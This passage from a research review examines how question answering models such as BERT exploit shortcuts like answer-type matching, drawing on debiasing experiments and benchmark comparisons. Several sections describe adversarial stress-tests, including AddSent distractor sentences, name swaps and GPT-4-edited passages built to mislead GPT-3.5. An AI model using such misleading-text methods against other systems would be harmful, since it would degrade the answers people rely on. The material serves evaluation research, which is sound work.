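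NER errors can also widen a gap. If the NER program misses names that the question answering model also finds difficult, it will put hard questions in the group without matching entities, and the model will appear to depend on entities more than it does.

### Training models to avoid the shortcut

Mikula and colleagues also tested three ways of making BERT less dependent on each feature:

- **Resampling** repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size.
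- **LearnedMixin** first trains a model that does well mainly on the easier group. It then trains the main model in combination with this one, so that the main model gains little from learning the same patterns.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains a model to imitate another model's predictions, but with less confidence on questions that a shortcut-based model finds easy.

The table shows the results of applying each method to the entity feature. The last three columns give the change in F1 on other datasets. One of these, AdversarialQA, contains questions that people wrote to fool a model.

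| Method | Score on weaker group (EM) | Entity gap | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.6 | 2.5 | – | – | – |
| Resampling | 79.4 | 1.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| LearnedMixin | 75.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 79.5 | 2.4 | −1.0 | +5.9 | +2.0 |

LearnedMixin removed the measured gap, but the model's score fell by three points on the lower-scoring group of questions and by at least 5.5 on the higher-scoring group. A model can close the gap by answering more of the easy questions incorrectly, so Mikula and colleagues also report the score on the lower-scoring group.

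Resampling gave a better result, with a smaller gap and a slightly higher score on the weaker group. But the two groups are almost the same size in the development set. If the same is true of the training set, resampling would hardly change the data, and the 0.9-point reduction in the gap could be due to chance.

Reducing one gap could also widen another. When LearnedMixin removed the entity gap, the gap for distance from question words grew by 3.8 points. Using confidence regularisation to correct any of the five other features tested widened the entity gap by 1.6 to 2.2 points. A model that loses one easy way of choosing an answer may rely more on another, as we would expect if models use type and context matching together.

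### Ten models trained on SQuAD

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to ten models. Five were among the most downloaded question answering models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five. All ten had learned extractive question answering from SQuAD alone.

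They report each gap as a percentage of the model's accuracy instead of in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 78% counts as a 2.5% loss. These figures are lower bounds because they keep the allowance for chance.

| Feature | Smallest loss (%) | Largest loss (%) | Average of the ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 10.2 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Distance from question words | 4.1 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
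| Entity match | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Rare words shared by question and answer | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Words shared by question and passage | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

As in the earlier work, losses were largest for answer length and second largest for distance from question words, where the average loss was about three times that for entities. But the gap for people in the earlier study works out at about 16% for answer length, larger than the loss for nine of the ten models. For entities, the gap for people is about 0.8%, slightly less than the smallest loss among the models.

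BERT-Base had the largest loss on entities, as well as on distance and answer length. A downloaded version of RoBERTa-Base had the smallest loss on entities, 1.1%, while the version that Štefánik and colleagues trained lost 2.6%. Both versions have the same design and were trained on the same questions, so details of training can matter as much as the choice of model.

Mikula and colleagues' entity feature counts all the entities in the passage that match the question word, but Štefánik and colleagues describe the shortcut as the assumption that the answer contains the first matching entity. That would be a different test, closer to Sen and Saffari's first-word baseline. In the St. Kazimierz passage, for example, the count is three, but the first matching entity is a date range for Krasinski Palace, which is the wrong answer.

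Štefánik and colleagues also state that they used the earlier study's software, so they probably measured the count and described it inaccurately. The results fit this explanation, because the five kinds of model that appear in both studies have similar average gaps, 2.6% in the earlier study (after conversion to percentages) and 2.4% for the versions in the later one. If both studies used the count, the later figures, like the earlier ones, compare passages that have a matching entity with passages that have none, and do not isolate competition between entities.

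### Why another dataset can hide the shortcut

Researchers often use out-of-distribution testing, in which a model is tested on a different dataset, to see whether it has learned more than the patterns of its training data. But if a model trained on SQuAD also does well on Natural Questions, that doesn't necessarily show a general ability to read, because the same shortcut may work on both datasets.

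Suppose type matching works on 75% of the questions in a new dataset. One model scores 90% on the questions where it works and 60% where it fails. Another model scores 80% on both. The first model has the higher overall score, 82.5% (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60), even though it depends much more on the shortcut.

To check how well such tests reveal shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues ranked their ten models separately by score on each dataset and by measured reliance on shortcuts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A high value here means the models with the best scores tend to rely least on shortcuts. One of the datasets, SearchQA, pairs questions with text from a search engine.

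| Test dataset | τ with average reliance on five shortcuts | τ with reliance on entity match |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Results on Natural Questions barely tracked average reliance. A τ of 0.09 means the two rankings agreed on about 55% of model pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. SearchQA did little better. Both were much less informative than the ordinary SQuAD score, which requires no second dataset.

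No dataset was a very good guide for entity match. NewsQA did best, followed by SQuAD itself and then the four others. With only ten models, values below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the order of the datasets in this column is uncertain. The models' losses on entities also differed by less than three percentage points, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

The poor results on Natural Questions and SearchQA may partly be due to the datasets' format. Štefánik and colleagues point out that SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and that Natural Questions passages contain references. A model that is not used to these features may score badly regardless of which shortcuts it has learned. DeBERTa, a large model, tied for first place on SQuAD but scored 54.2 EM on Natural Questions, below both versions of the smaller RoBERTa-Base.

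Shared shortcuts are another reason, and Mikula and colleagues tested for them directly. They trained RoBERTa-Large on different datasets and measured its gaps on the same SQuAD questions:

| Training dataset | Entity gap | Distance gap | Answer-length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.0 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| Natural Questions | 5.4 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | 3.9 | 5.2 | 43.2 |

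The model trained on Natural Questions had the largest entity gap, six times that of the model trained on SQuAD. This is plausible because the short answers in Natural Questions are typically entities, so a tendency to select names and dates may help a model do well on it. AdversarialQA had the opposite effect, which suggests that the shortcut works less well on questions written to fool a model.

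The later study's average losses are less useful on this point. Štefánik and colleagues report that, when shortcuts did not apply, models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost on average about five times as much accuracy as one trained on SQuAD. But the earlier gaps suggest that, for TriviaQA, most of this loss comes from answer length. A model that has learned to give short answers will do badly on SQuAD questions that need long ones, even if it has read the passage correctly.

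The attempts to retrain BERT also show that an out-of-distribution score can mislead. LearnedMixin eliminated the entity gap but lowered BERT's score on Natural Questions by 9.5 points, while confidence regularisation left the gap almost unchanged and raised the score by 5.9. From the Natural Questions scores alone, one might conclude that confidence regularisation had stopped BERT from relying on a shortcut.

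*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports that, in many cases, a model's score on its original dataset is enough to determine its score on others. Testing on a second dataset may therefore add little information, and any advantage the model gets from matching answer types may raise both scores.

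## Training models on examples that favour the shortcut

Researchers can train models on sets of questions in which a shortcut works for all or a known share, then measure how the models' scores change on a fixed set of test questions. Because the test questions stay the same, differences in their difficulty cannot explain the change, as they could if researchers compared scores on different groups of questions.

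### Three shortcuts that work equally well

Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, list four kinds of shortcut that researchers have detected: entity type, text overlap, answer position and statistical bias. Shinoda and colleagues tested which of three rules a model prefers when its training data give it no reason to choose:

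- **Position:** the answer is in the first sentence of the passage.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- **Type matching:** the answer is the only named entity of its type in the passage.

They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base only on questions where all three rules work, then tested them on questions where only one does. For example, only type matching leads to the answer if a "who" question is answered in the third sentence of the passage, the fifth sentence shares more words with the question, and the passage names only one person.

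On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best where only position worked. They learned the other two rules less readily, and scored higher where more than one rule worked. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the models learn shortcuts in combination.

The inherent difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain the models' preference for position. When only position works, the passage has at least two entities of the right type, so a careful reader has to choose between them, but when only type matching works, there is just one. If the number of candidates decided the scores, the models should have done better on the questions with one candidate.

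### Measuring how easy a shortcut is to learn

Shinoda and colleagues also used description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit a set of answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. The sender and receiver use the same model and train it as they go:

1. The sender transmits a small block of answers. The model has learned nothing yet, so these cost the most.
2. Both sides train the model on the answers sent so far.
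3. The model assigns probabilities to the possible answers in the next block. If it gives the correct answer a probability of p, sending that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/16 costs four.
4. They repeat the process with larger blocks, retraining the model from scratch each time.

The description length is the total cost. A model that learns quickly soon gives the correct answers high probabilities, which keeps the total low.

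The researchers calculated this separately for questions where only one of the rules works. The table gives the results, in kilobits (thousands of bits), from the Japanese version of the study, 篠田, 菅原 and 相澤 (2024), *質問応答モデルはどのショートカットを優先して学習するか？*. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Dataset and model | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
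| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| Natural Questions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

The SQuAD totals cover 1,400 answers, so BERT needed an average of 3.3 bits per answer for position and 4.1 for type matching. At those averages, the correct answer typically had a probability of about 1 in 10 for position and 1 in 17 for type matching. The Natural Questions totals cover 4,000 answers, so they are not comparable with the SQuAD totals.

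Type matching is the hardest rule to learn on SQuAD, but it swaps places with word matching on Natural Questions. The swap is uncertain because BERT's totals for the two rules differ by 0.48 kilobits, while its total for type matching had a standard deviation of 0.55 across the five runs. The advantage of position on Natural Questions is much larger. On SQuAD, RoBERTa is an exception because it learned word matching most easily.

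Description length measures how hard the questions are to learn as a whole, which can differ from how hard the shortcut is to learn. In the type-matching group, the answer is never in the first sentence or in the sentence that best matches the question. Either restriction could increase the description length, even for a model that finds names easily. RoBERTa also had lower description lengths than BERT in every group, and the researchers suggest that the measure partly reflects a model's general ability.

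They looked for an explanation in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They made small random changes to the parameters of models that had each learned one shortcut, and recorded how the loss changed. The loss was lower and rose more gently around the models that had learned the position shortcut. Training may therefore reach that solution more easily, though this is a correlation and does not show why position has the advantage.

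### Adding questions where the shortcut fails

If a model relies on a shortcut because it usually works in training, adding anti-shortcut examples, on which the shortcut fails, should reduce that reliance. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of these examples in a training set of fixed size, then compared scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut test questions.

All of the shortcuts produced a clear gap when the training set contained only shortcut examples. The gap for position closed when 70% of the training examples were anti-shortcut, but the gaps for type matching and word matching persisted at almost every proportion. The researchers conclude that rebalancing the training set is not enough for these two shortcuts and that the model or the training objective may also need to change.

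But a persistent gap does not necessarily mean that the model still relies on the shortcut. Every anti-shortcut question for type matching has at least two candidates (names of the right type), which may make it harder for any reader. A model that works out the answer from the text 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among the candidates would score 100% when there is one candidate and about 87% (80 + 20/3) when there are three. That is a gap of 13 points, even though the model reads both groups of passages equally well.

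The added examples also teach different things about position and type matching. An anti-shortcut example for position has its answer outside the first sentence, so a model that prefers the first sentence gets it wrong. An anti-shortcut example for type matching still has an answer of the expected type. If the question asks for a person, training on it penalises a model for choosing the wrong person, but not for considering only people. No proportion of such examples would teach a model to ignore types, and ignoring them would make it a worse reader.

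Research on simpler tasks supports this explanation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to an answer, such as punctuation, from those that a model needs but that are not sufficient alone. In experiments with artificial data, the necessary features remained easy to recover from a model's internal representations, even when the training data were balanced so that the feature alone did not predict the answer. Expected answer type is also necessary but not sufficient, so a model is likely to keep using it after rebalancing.

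Human scores on Shinoda and colleagues' two groups of questions would help separate these explanations. Mikula and colleagues' human comparison does not settle the matter, because they probably split the data into passages with no matching entity and passages with at least one.

### Two versions of the same question

Lai and colleagues controlled for more of these differences by making two versions of each question. They started with SQuAD questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", and dropped any whose answer sentence contained another entity of the matching type. They paraphrased each remaining question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They discarded any paraphrase that still shared more than a quarter of its main words with the answer sentence, so that word matching would not be enough to find the answer.

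In one example, the question "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?" became "Who was named the most influential music girl?" The passage reports that *Forbes* gave Beyoncé this rating, and another sentence mentions an album with Lisa. The challenging version keeps both sentences, so a model has to recognise the paraphrase to choose between the two women. The shortcut version omits the sentence about Lisa, leaving Beyoncé as the only person named.

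This produced 7,072 pairs, 6,306 for training and 766 for testing. The researchers could then change the share of shortcut versions while keeping the same questions and answers. BiDAF's F1 on the challenging test questions was 69 when all the training questions were challenging, but 55 when 90% were shortcut versions. Its score on the shortcut test questions changed much less. BERT scored higher overall, but it also did worse on challenging questions after training on more shortcut ones.

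One of the challenging questions asks when Luther graduated, and the passage contains two dates. Trained only on challenging questions, BiDAF chose the correct date, 1506. When shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training set, it still looked for a date but no longer connected "graduate" with "received his master's degree".

The pairs are imperfect. The published procedure does not require removing any sentence, so a passage with only one candidate from the start could give two identical versions. Lai and colleagues checked 40 pairs by hand, half of them from a second dataset built to study word matching. Of the 36 challenging questions that could be answered, 30 required paraphrasing, and the relevant shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions. Such errors would usually make the measured effect smaller.

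Even with no shortcut questions in training, both models did much better on the shortcut versions. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among entities of the right type, which gives some correct answers on challenging questions and more on shortcut ones. To prevent this, they built a variant by removing the competing sentences from every passage, then replacing all the names, dates and places. In the challenging version, the replacements could be of any type, so *Forbes* might rate "America" as the most powerful female musician. In the shortcut version, each replacement had the same type as the original, so Beyoncé became "Bella".

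After training only on challenging questions, each model scored about the same on both versions. The researchers take this as evidence that guessing by type had caused the earlier gap. But the variant also gives both versions the same sentences, while the original challenging passages had extra sentences and candidates. Removing that difference could also explain why the gap closed.

The variant is more informative when the training mix changes. A higher share of shortcut questions again widened the gap between the two versions. The number of competing sentences cannot explain this, because it is now the same in both versions. The versions do differ in whether the question word helps to identify the answer, so this is good evidence that models learn to rely on types when their training data reward it. The altered passages are often nonsensical, but equally so whatever mix a model trains on.

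### When each solution appears

To find out whether type matching is easier to learn than paraphrasing, Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on 1,000 shortcut questions and 1,000 challenging ones. It reached 90 F1 after 250 training steps on the shortcut questions and after 350 on the challenging ones. They also blocked some of the values that BERT's last layer passes to the part that chooses the answer. BERT could reach 91 F1 on the shortcut questions with 96 values available, but needed 384 to do so on the challenging ones.

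These scores are for the questions BERT trained on, so they show how easily it could fit them, not how well it would answer new ones. As in the description-length comparison, having fewer candidates could also make the shortcut questions easier to fit for more than one reason.

When the researchers mixed shortcut and challenging versions of the questions in training, scores on the shortcut questions rose first. With only 10% shortcut questions, BiDAF's gap between the two grew quickly over roughly the first 300 steps, peaked at 27 points and later fell to 24. Its score on challenging questions passed 60 F1. With 90% shortcut questions, its score on shortcut questions stayed at about 85, while its score on challenging ones barely moved over the next 800 steps.

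Lai and colleagues suggest that this happens because training makes whatever change reduces the overall error fastest. If 900 of 1,000 questions are shortcut questions, a model that has learned to match types can already answer most of the set, and only the other 100 require it to learn paraphrasing. If the proportions are reversed, type matching still reduces the error early on, but 900 questions require more than type matching.

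### How many ordinary questions reward type matching

The effect on a model trained on ordinary data depends on how often type matching works in that data. Lai and colleagues do not estimate how often it works in SQuAD. Their training pairs come from about 7% of SQuAD's training questions, but that figure reflects their filters, and they created many of the single-candidate passages themselves by deleting sentences.

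Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) provide a more direct estimate in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. They trained some models on the passage and only the question word, and others on the passage with no question. They split each dataset in half and used models trained on one half to answer the questions in the other. Every question has an answer in its passage, so blank answers do not inflate the results as they can on SQuAD 2.0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. HotpotQA contains questions written to require information from more than one paragraph.

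| Dataset | Question word only | No question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 8.6 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 9.0 |

A model given only the passage and the question word could answer 17.9% of the questions in SQuAD and 47.5% of those in Natural Questions. It could answer many of these from the passage alone, perhaps by picking the most prominent entity. Adding the question word raised the share by about nine points on both datasets. That increase may underestimate the effect of type matching, since "what" and "which" reveal little about the answer's type without the noun that follows.

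Shortcut questions make up 17.9% of SQuAD, far below the 90% at which Lai and colleagues recorded their largest effect. If BiDAF's 14-point loss grew in proportion to the share of shortcut questions, a share of 18% would lower its score on challenging questions by about three points. This is only a rough estimate, because the share is probably higher among "who", "when" and "where" questions and the loss may not grow evenly. It suggests that the drop in the experiment is several times larger than the drop to expect from training on SQuAD itself.

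### From biased training sets to ordinary ones

Position bias provides a useful check, because researchers have tested it under both kinds of training. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence, and separately on all 87,599 training questions. These are the F1 scores on the development set:

| Training questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer in a later sentence | All |
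|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| All of SQuAD | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

A random training sample of the same size gave an overall score of 85.1, so the smaller training set does not explain the collapse. The biased set also contained enough information to learn a better method. When Ko and colleagues used LearnedMixin to discourage BERT from learning the position of the answers, training on the same questions gave an overall score of 81.6.

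Yet after ordinary training on the full SQuAD dataset, BERT showed no position gap. This fits Shinoda and colleagues' mixing experiment, in which the gap closed when 70% of the training examples were anti-shortcut ones, since about 68% of SQuAD's training answers are outside the first sentence. Models learned the position shortcut more readily than the others in the controlled experiments, so how easily a model can learn a shortcut is a poor guide to how much it uses that shortcut after ordinary training.

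The same caution applies to type matching, though the position result does not show that ordinary training removes type matching, because ordinary data contain many questions where a preference for first sentences fails but relatively few where the answer is of an unexpected type.

Another way to rebalance training is to give less weight to questions that shortcuts solve. Wu and colleagues did this with four shortcut-based models, including those that saw only the question word or no question. A training question lost weight only if all four could answer it, which was true of 3.4% of SQuAD questions and 23.2% of Natural Questions. They chose this cautious rule because 61.9% of SQuAD questions could be answered by at least one of the four models, so removing every such question would discard much of the training data.

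With this weighting, BERT's exact-match score on Natural Questions rose from 63.7 to 64.9, and its average on six other datasets rose from 34.0 to 35.7. These gains cannot be attributed specifically to less type matching, because the questions given less weight could be answered by several shortcuts. The method also trains BERT to imitate another model's probabilities, which can improve scores by itself.

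All of these experiments train a model on a question answering dataset. Large language models can answer from a few examples in a prompt, without further training, so they have no such dataset from which to learn a shortcut. But 篠田 and colleagues cite studies in which biased examples in the prompt also led language models to use shortcuts and give worse answers. They leave investigating the causes to future work.

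## Changing the names in passages and questions

Researchers can also change the names in the test without changing the model's training. If the answer changes when they add or replace a single name, it must depend on that name. This is the most direct evidence of which cues a model uses, although many of these edits change several cues at once.

### Adding a sentence with a false answer

The best-known test of this kind is AddSent, which Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built from 1,000 questions in SQuAD's development set. One of their examples asks which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. They create a misleading sentence in four steps:

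1. A program alters the question so that the correct answer no longer fits. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, and some other words with their opposites. Here, "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. The program chooses a false answer of the same type as the real one. It has 26 types and one false answer for each. Here, "Prague" becomes "Chicago".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
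4. Paid workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

The new sentence goes at the end of the passage. "Prague" is still the correct answer, because the added sentence is about someone else. The workers produce up to five versions for each question, and AddSent uses the one the model answers worst. A milder test, AddOneSent, picks one at random. The table gives F1 scores from 2017.

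| | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The models lost an average of 29 points on AddOneSent, while people lost about three. People lost more on AddSent, but mostly through ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to lower the score because AddSent keeps the worst of several attempts. When one of Jia and Liang's four main models answered a question correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

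These results show that the models often failed to check whether a sentence was about the right person or event. They do not isolate the effect of type matching, because the added sentence contains many of the question's words as well as a name of the right type. In another example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage names two quarterbacks, Peyton Manning and John Elway, and a version of BiDAF correctly chose Elway. It switched to Jeff Dean when the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage. Type alone cannot explain the switch, because the model had already chosen Elway over another quarterback, and the added sentence also resembled the question.

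Jia and Liang confirmed that shared words matter. Of the questions that this version of BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The model also did better on short questions, where changing a word or two leaves few words that the added sentence can share with the question.

A sentence can mislead a model without containing a believable false answer. In a variant called AddCommon, a program searched for the sequence of ten common English words that most lowered a particular model's score. The average F1 of the four main models fell from about 76 to 46. In AddSent itself, the false answer sometimes matches the type of the correct answer only very roughly. For a question about a division of the television network ABC, the false answer was "Central Park".

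Training on such sentences helped less than it first appeared to. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with similar sentences added to its training passages, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names such as Jeff Dean. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) responded to this problem by varying both the sentence's position and the false answers.

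Later models resist AddSent better. In 2020, a large version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 66.0 F1 on AddSent and 74.9 on AddOneSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA, a model from 2020. The smaller model's exact match score fell from 78.2 on SQuAD to 54.0 on AddSent, and the larger model's fell from 85.5 to 68.9. Their AddSent set has 3,560 examples, so it probably includes several versions of many questions. If so, their AddSent scores are averages over the added sentences and should be compared with AddOneSent scores.

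Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also sorted the smaller model's errors. They judged that in 29.9% of these errors the model found the right type of answer but took the wrong instance from a misleading sentence. In a separate breakdown, however, they attributed only 20.7% of errors to such sentences, so the labels must be rough.

### Unanswerable questions with a plausible answer

AddSent always leaves the correct answer in the passage, whereas the paragraphs for SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions contain only a plausible wrong answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues required this wrong answer so that a model could not identify unanswerable questions just by checking whether the paragraph contains an answer of the right type.

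The workers who wrote these questions saw each paragraph with its existing SQuAD questions as inspiration. They wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph and highlighted a plausible answer to each. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name and marked the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the plausible answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 21% depended on a swapped name, number or date. Others used negation or opposites, or asked for information the paragraph did not give.

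The best model tested in 2018 scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where declining every question would have scored 48.9. Humans scored 91.2 and 89.5. The model's drop of almost 20 points reflects both the plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0 and the new requirement to decline questions the passage doesn't answer.

Comparing SQuAD 2.0 with two kinds of automatically made unanswerable question helps separate these effects. The first kind pairs a SQuAD question with another paragraph from the same article, which may contain nothing of the right type. The second keeps the original paragraph but edits the question by rule, for instance by swapping a name. The paragraph still contains the old answer, so there is nearly always a plausible wrong answer. The best model, trained separately for each test, scored 83.0 F1 with the first kind and 89.6 with the second, compared with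 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0's development set.

A span of the right type is therefore not enough to make an unanswerable question hard. If the model had chosen answers only by type, the rule-edited questions should have been harder than the other automatic kind. But the model may have learned to recognise signs of automatic editing, which would make those questions easier for a reason unrelated to comprehension.

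When a model answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the worker's plausible one 49–55% of the time. People made fewer of these mistakes, but when they did, their answers matched 46% of the time. A match shows that the span was attractive, but not whether its type or its surroundings made it so.

### Swapping a name in the question

The opposite approach keeps the passage and changes a name in the question. In an example from *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020), BERT correctly answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 98%, when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

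The term "undersensitivity" refers to a model's failure to react to a change that should alter its answer. To find such failures, researchers used a program to replace names in the question with others of the same type, from a pool of about 5,000 per type. It tried up to 256 replacements at a time and could make up to six successive changes. It counted a question as vulnerable if any altered version made the model more confident in its original answer.

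By this measure, 54.7% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions that a large BERT model answered were vulnerable. The figure was 34.5% for RoBERTa and 37.3% for a smaller BERT model on NewsQA. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful changes and judged that 84 produced a well-formed question with a different answer or no answer.

These rates come from a search for the worst case, so they do not mean that an ordinary swap leaves the answer unchanged half the time. With one change and up to 32 replacements to choose from, the program succeeded on 34% of questions, so a single random replacement could succeed anywhere from about 1% to 34% of the time. However, the measure leaves out cases where the model kept its answer but became slightly less confident, even though the model also failed to use the name in the question in those cases.

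An unchanged answer is consistent with type matching, because the altered question still asks for the same type of thing. It is also consistent with context matching, because the Oppenheimer question still contains "renamed", "Spanish" and "attack", which are enough to find the right sentence.

The results for "what" questions are more specific evidence that models rely on entity type. "What" questions made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the others. Given the overall rate, these shares imply that about 47% of "what" questions were vulnerable, compared with 62% of the rest. Welbl and colleagues suggest that models can rely less on type when the question word gives little indication of it.

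They also showed that training on questions with swapped names can make a model less dependent on answer type. They trained BERT on SQuAD questions whose passages contained only one person, date or number that could be the answer, then tested it on passages with several. In a second version, they added questions with swapped names, marked as unanswerable, to the training data. The table gives F1 scores on the same test questions.

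| Answer type | Ordinary training | With swapped questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 |

The swapped questions still ask for a person, date or number, and the passage still contains one, so the model has to use the other words in the question to learn when to decline. The gains of 3.5 to 10.9 points suggest that this also helped it choose among several candidates. When Welbl and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of passages, some with one candidate and some with several, it scored between 78 and 82 F1. But it was tested on the same mixture, which made the test easier, so the remaining gap is hard to interpret.

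### Renaming the answer

A model may choose a name because of what it has learned about that person or place, not because of the name's type. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* by renaming the correct answer. An NER program found questions whose answers were people, organisations or places such as countries and cities. A second program then chose a replacement of the same kind, such as a male first name for a male first name, and substituted it throughout the passage, question and reference answer. The facts in the passage otherwise stayed the same.

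The replacement names were either taken from other answers in the test set and databases of real names, or made of random letters, such as "Uqlcs". The table gives BERT's exact-match scores.

| Dataset | Original name | Name from another answer | Name from a database | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
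| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT lost only 4.3 points on SQuAD even when names were replaced with random letters, but it lost 48 on TriviaQA. The researchers think the difference arises because TriviaQA and SearchQA were built by searching for passages that contain the answer, without checking that the passages support it. Training on such passages encourages a model to learn facts such as that Jack Higgins is an author, more than to look for evidence in the text.

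Places were the hardest to rename. These are the points that BERT lost with names from databases:

| Dataset | People | Organisations | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| HotpotQA | 2.3 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 16.8 | 36.3 |

Yan and colleagues point out that TriviaQA's training passages contain only about 12,000 different place names, compared with 54,000 names of people, so BERT was trained on a narrower range of places. They also trained a separate NER model on SQuAD passages. It recognised 84.4% of the original place answers, but only 43.2% after they replaced these with names from databases. For people, the figures were 75.6% and 58.0%.

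Unfamiliar names therefore disrupt both the model's use of what it memorised about the original name and its ability to tell what type of name it is reading. Substituting names from other answers in the test set separates these effects better, because the NER model recognised those names almost as well as the originals. Most of the resulting loss should come from losing the benefit of memorised knowledge. BERT lost 2.5 points on SQuAD and 14.4 on TriviaQA. These figures may be slightly too high because some substitutions were invalid. In a check of 30 TriviaQA questions about people, 87% of the substitutions were valid.

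BERT's performance on SQuAD thus depended little on particular names. Renaming can reveal reliance on memory, but it can't rule out type matching, because each replacement has the same type as the original. A model that picks the only person in a passage would still be right after the renaming.

Changing the names of people does not always lower scores less than changing the names of places. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names into SQuAD 2.0 and found that people were the most challenging type. Yan and colleagues used American names for people in their main test, but when they tried romanised Chinese names on TriviaQA, BERT scored 9.8 points lower than with American ones. How familiar the replacement is may matter more than whether it names a person or a place.

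### Passages edited by GPT-4

Language models can write misleading passages that read more naturally than those produced by AddSent's rules. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, used GPT-4 to edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA. They discarded edits that changed the meaning and kept the remaining 490 questions as a dataset called ShortcutQA.

GPT-4 first wrote a sentence that answered a version of the question with one important detail changed. It could then lengthen the sentence, and the researchers tried it at both ends of the passage. Finally, GPT-4 moved the correct answer further from words in the question and rewrote the text around it with fewer of those words. At each stage, the researchers kept the version that most misled GPT-3.5. In one example, the question is when a museum received the Talbot Hughes collection, and the correct answer is 1913. The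 edited passage opens with the statement that the museum received the Picasso collection in 1998.

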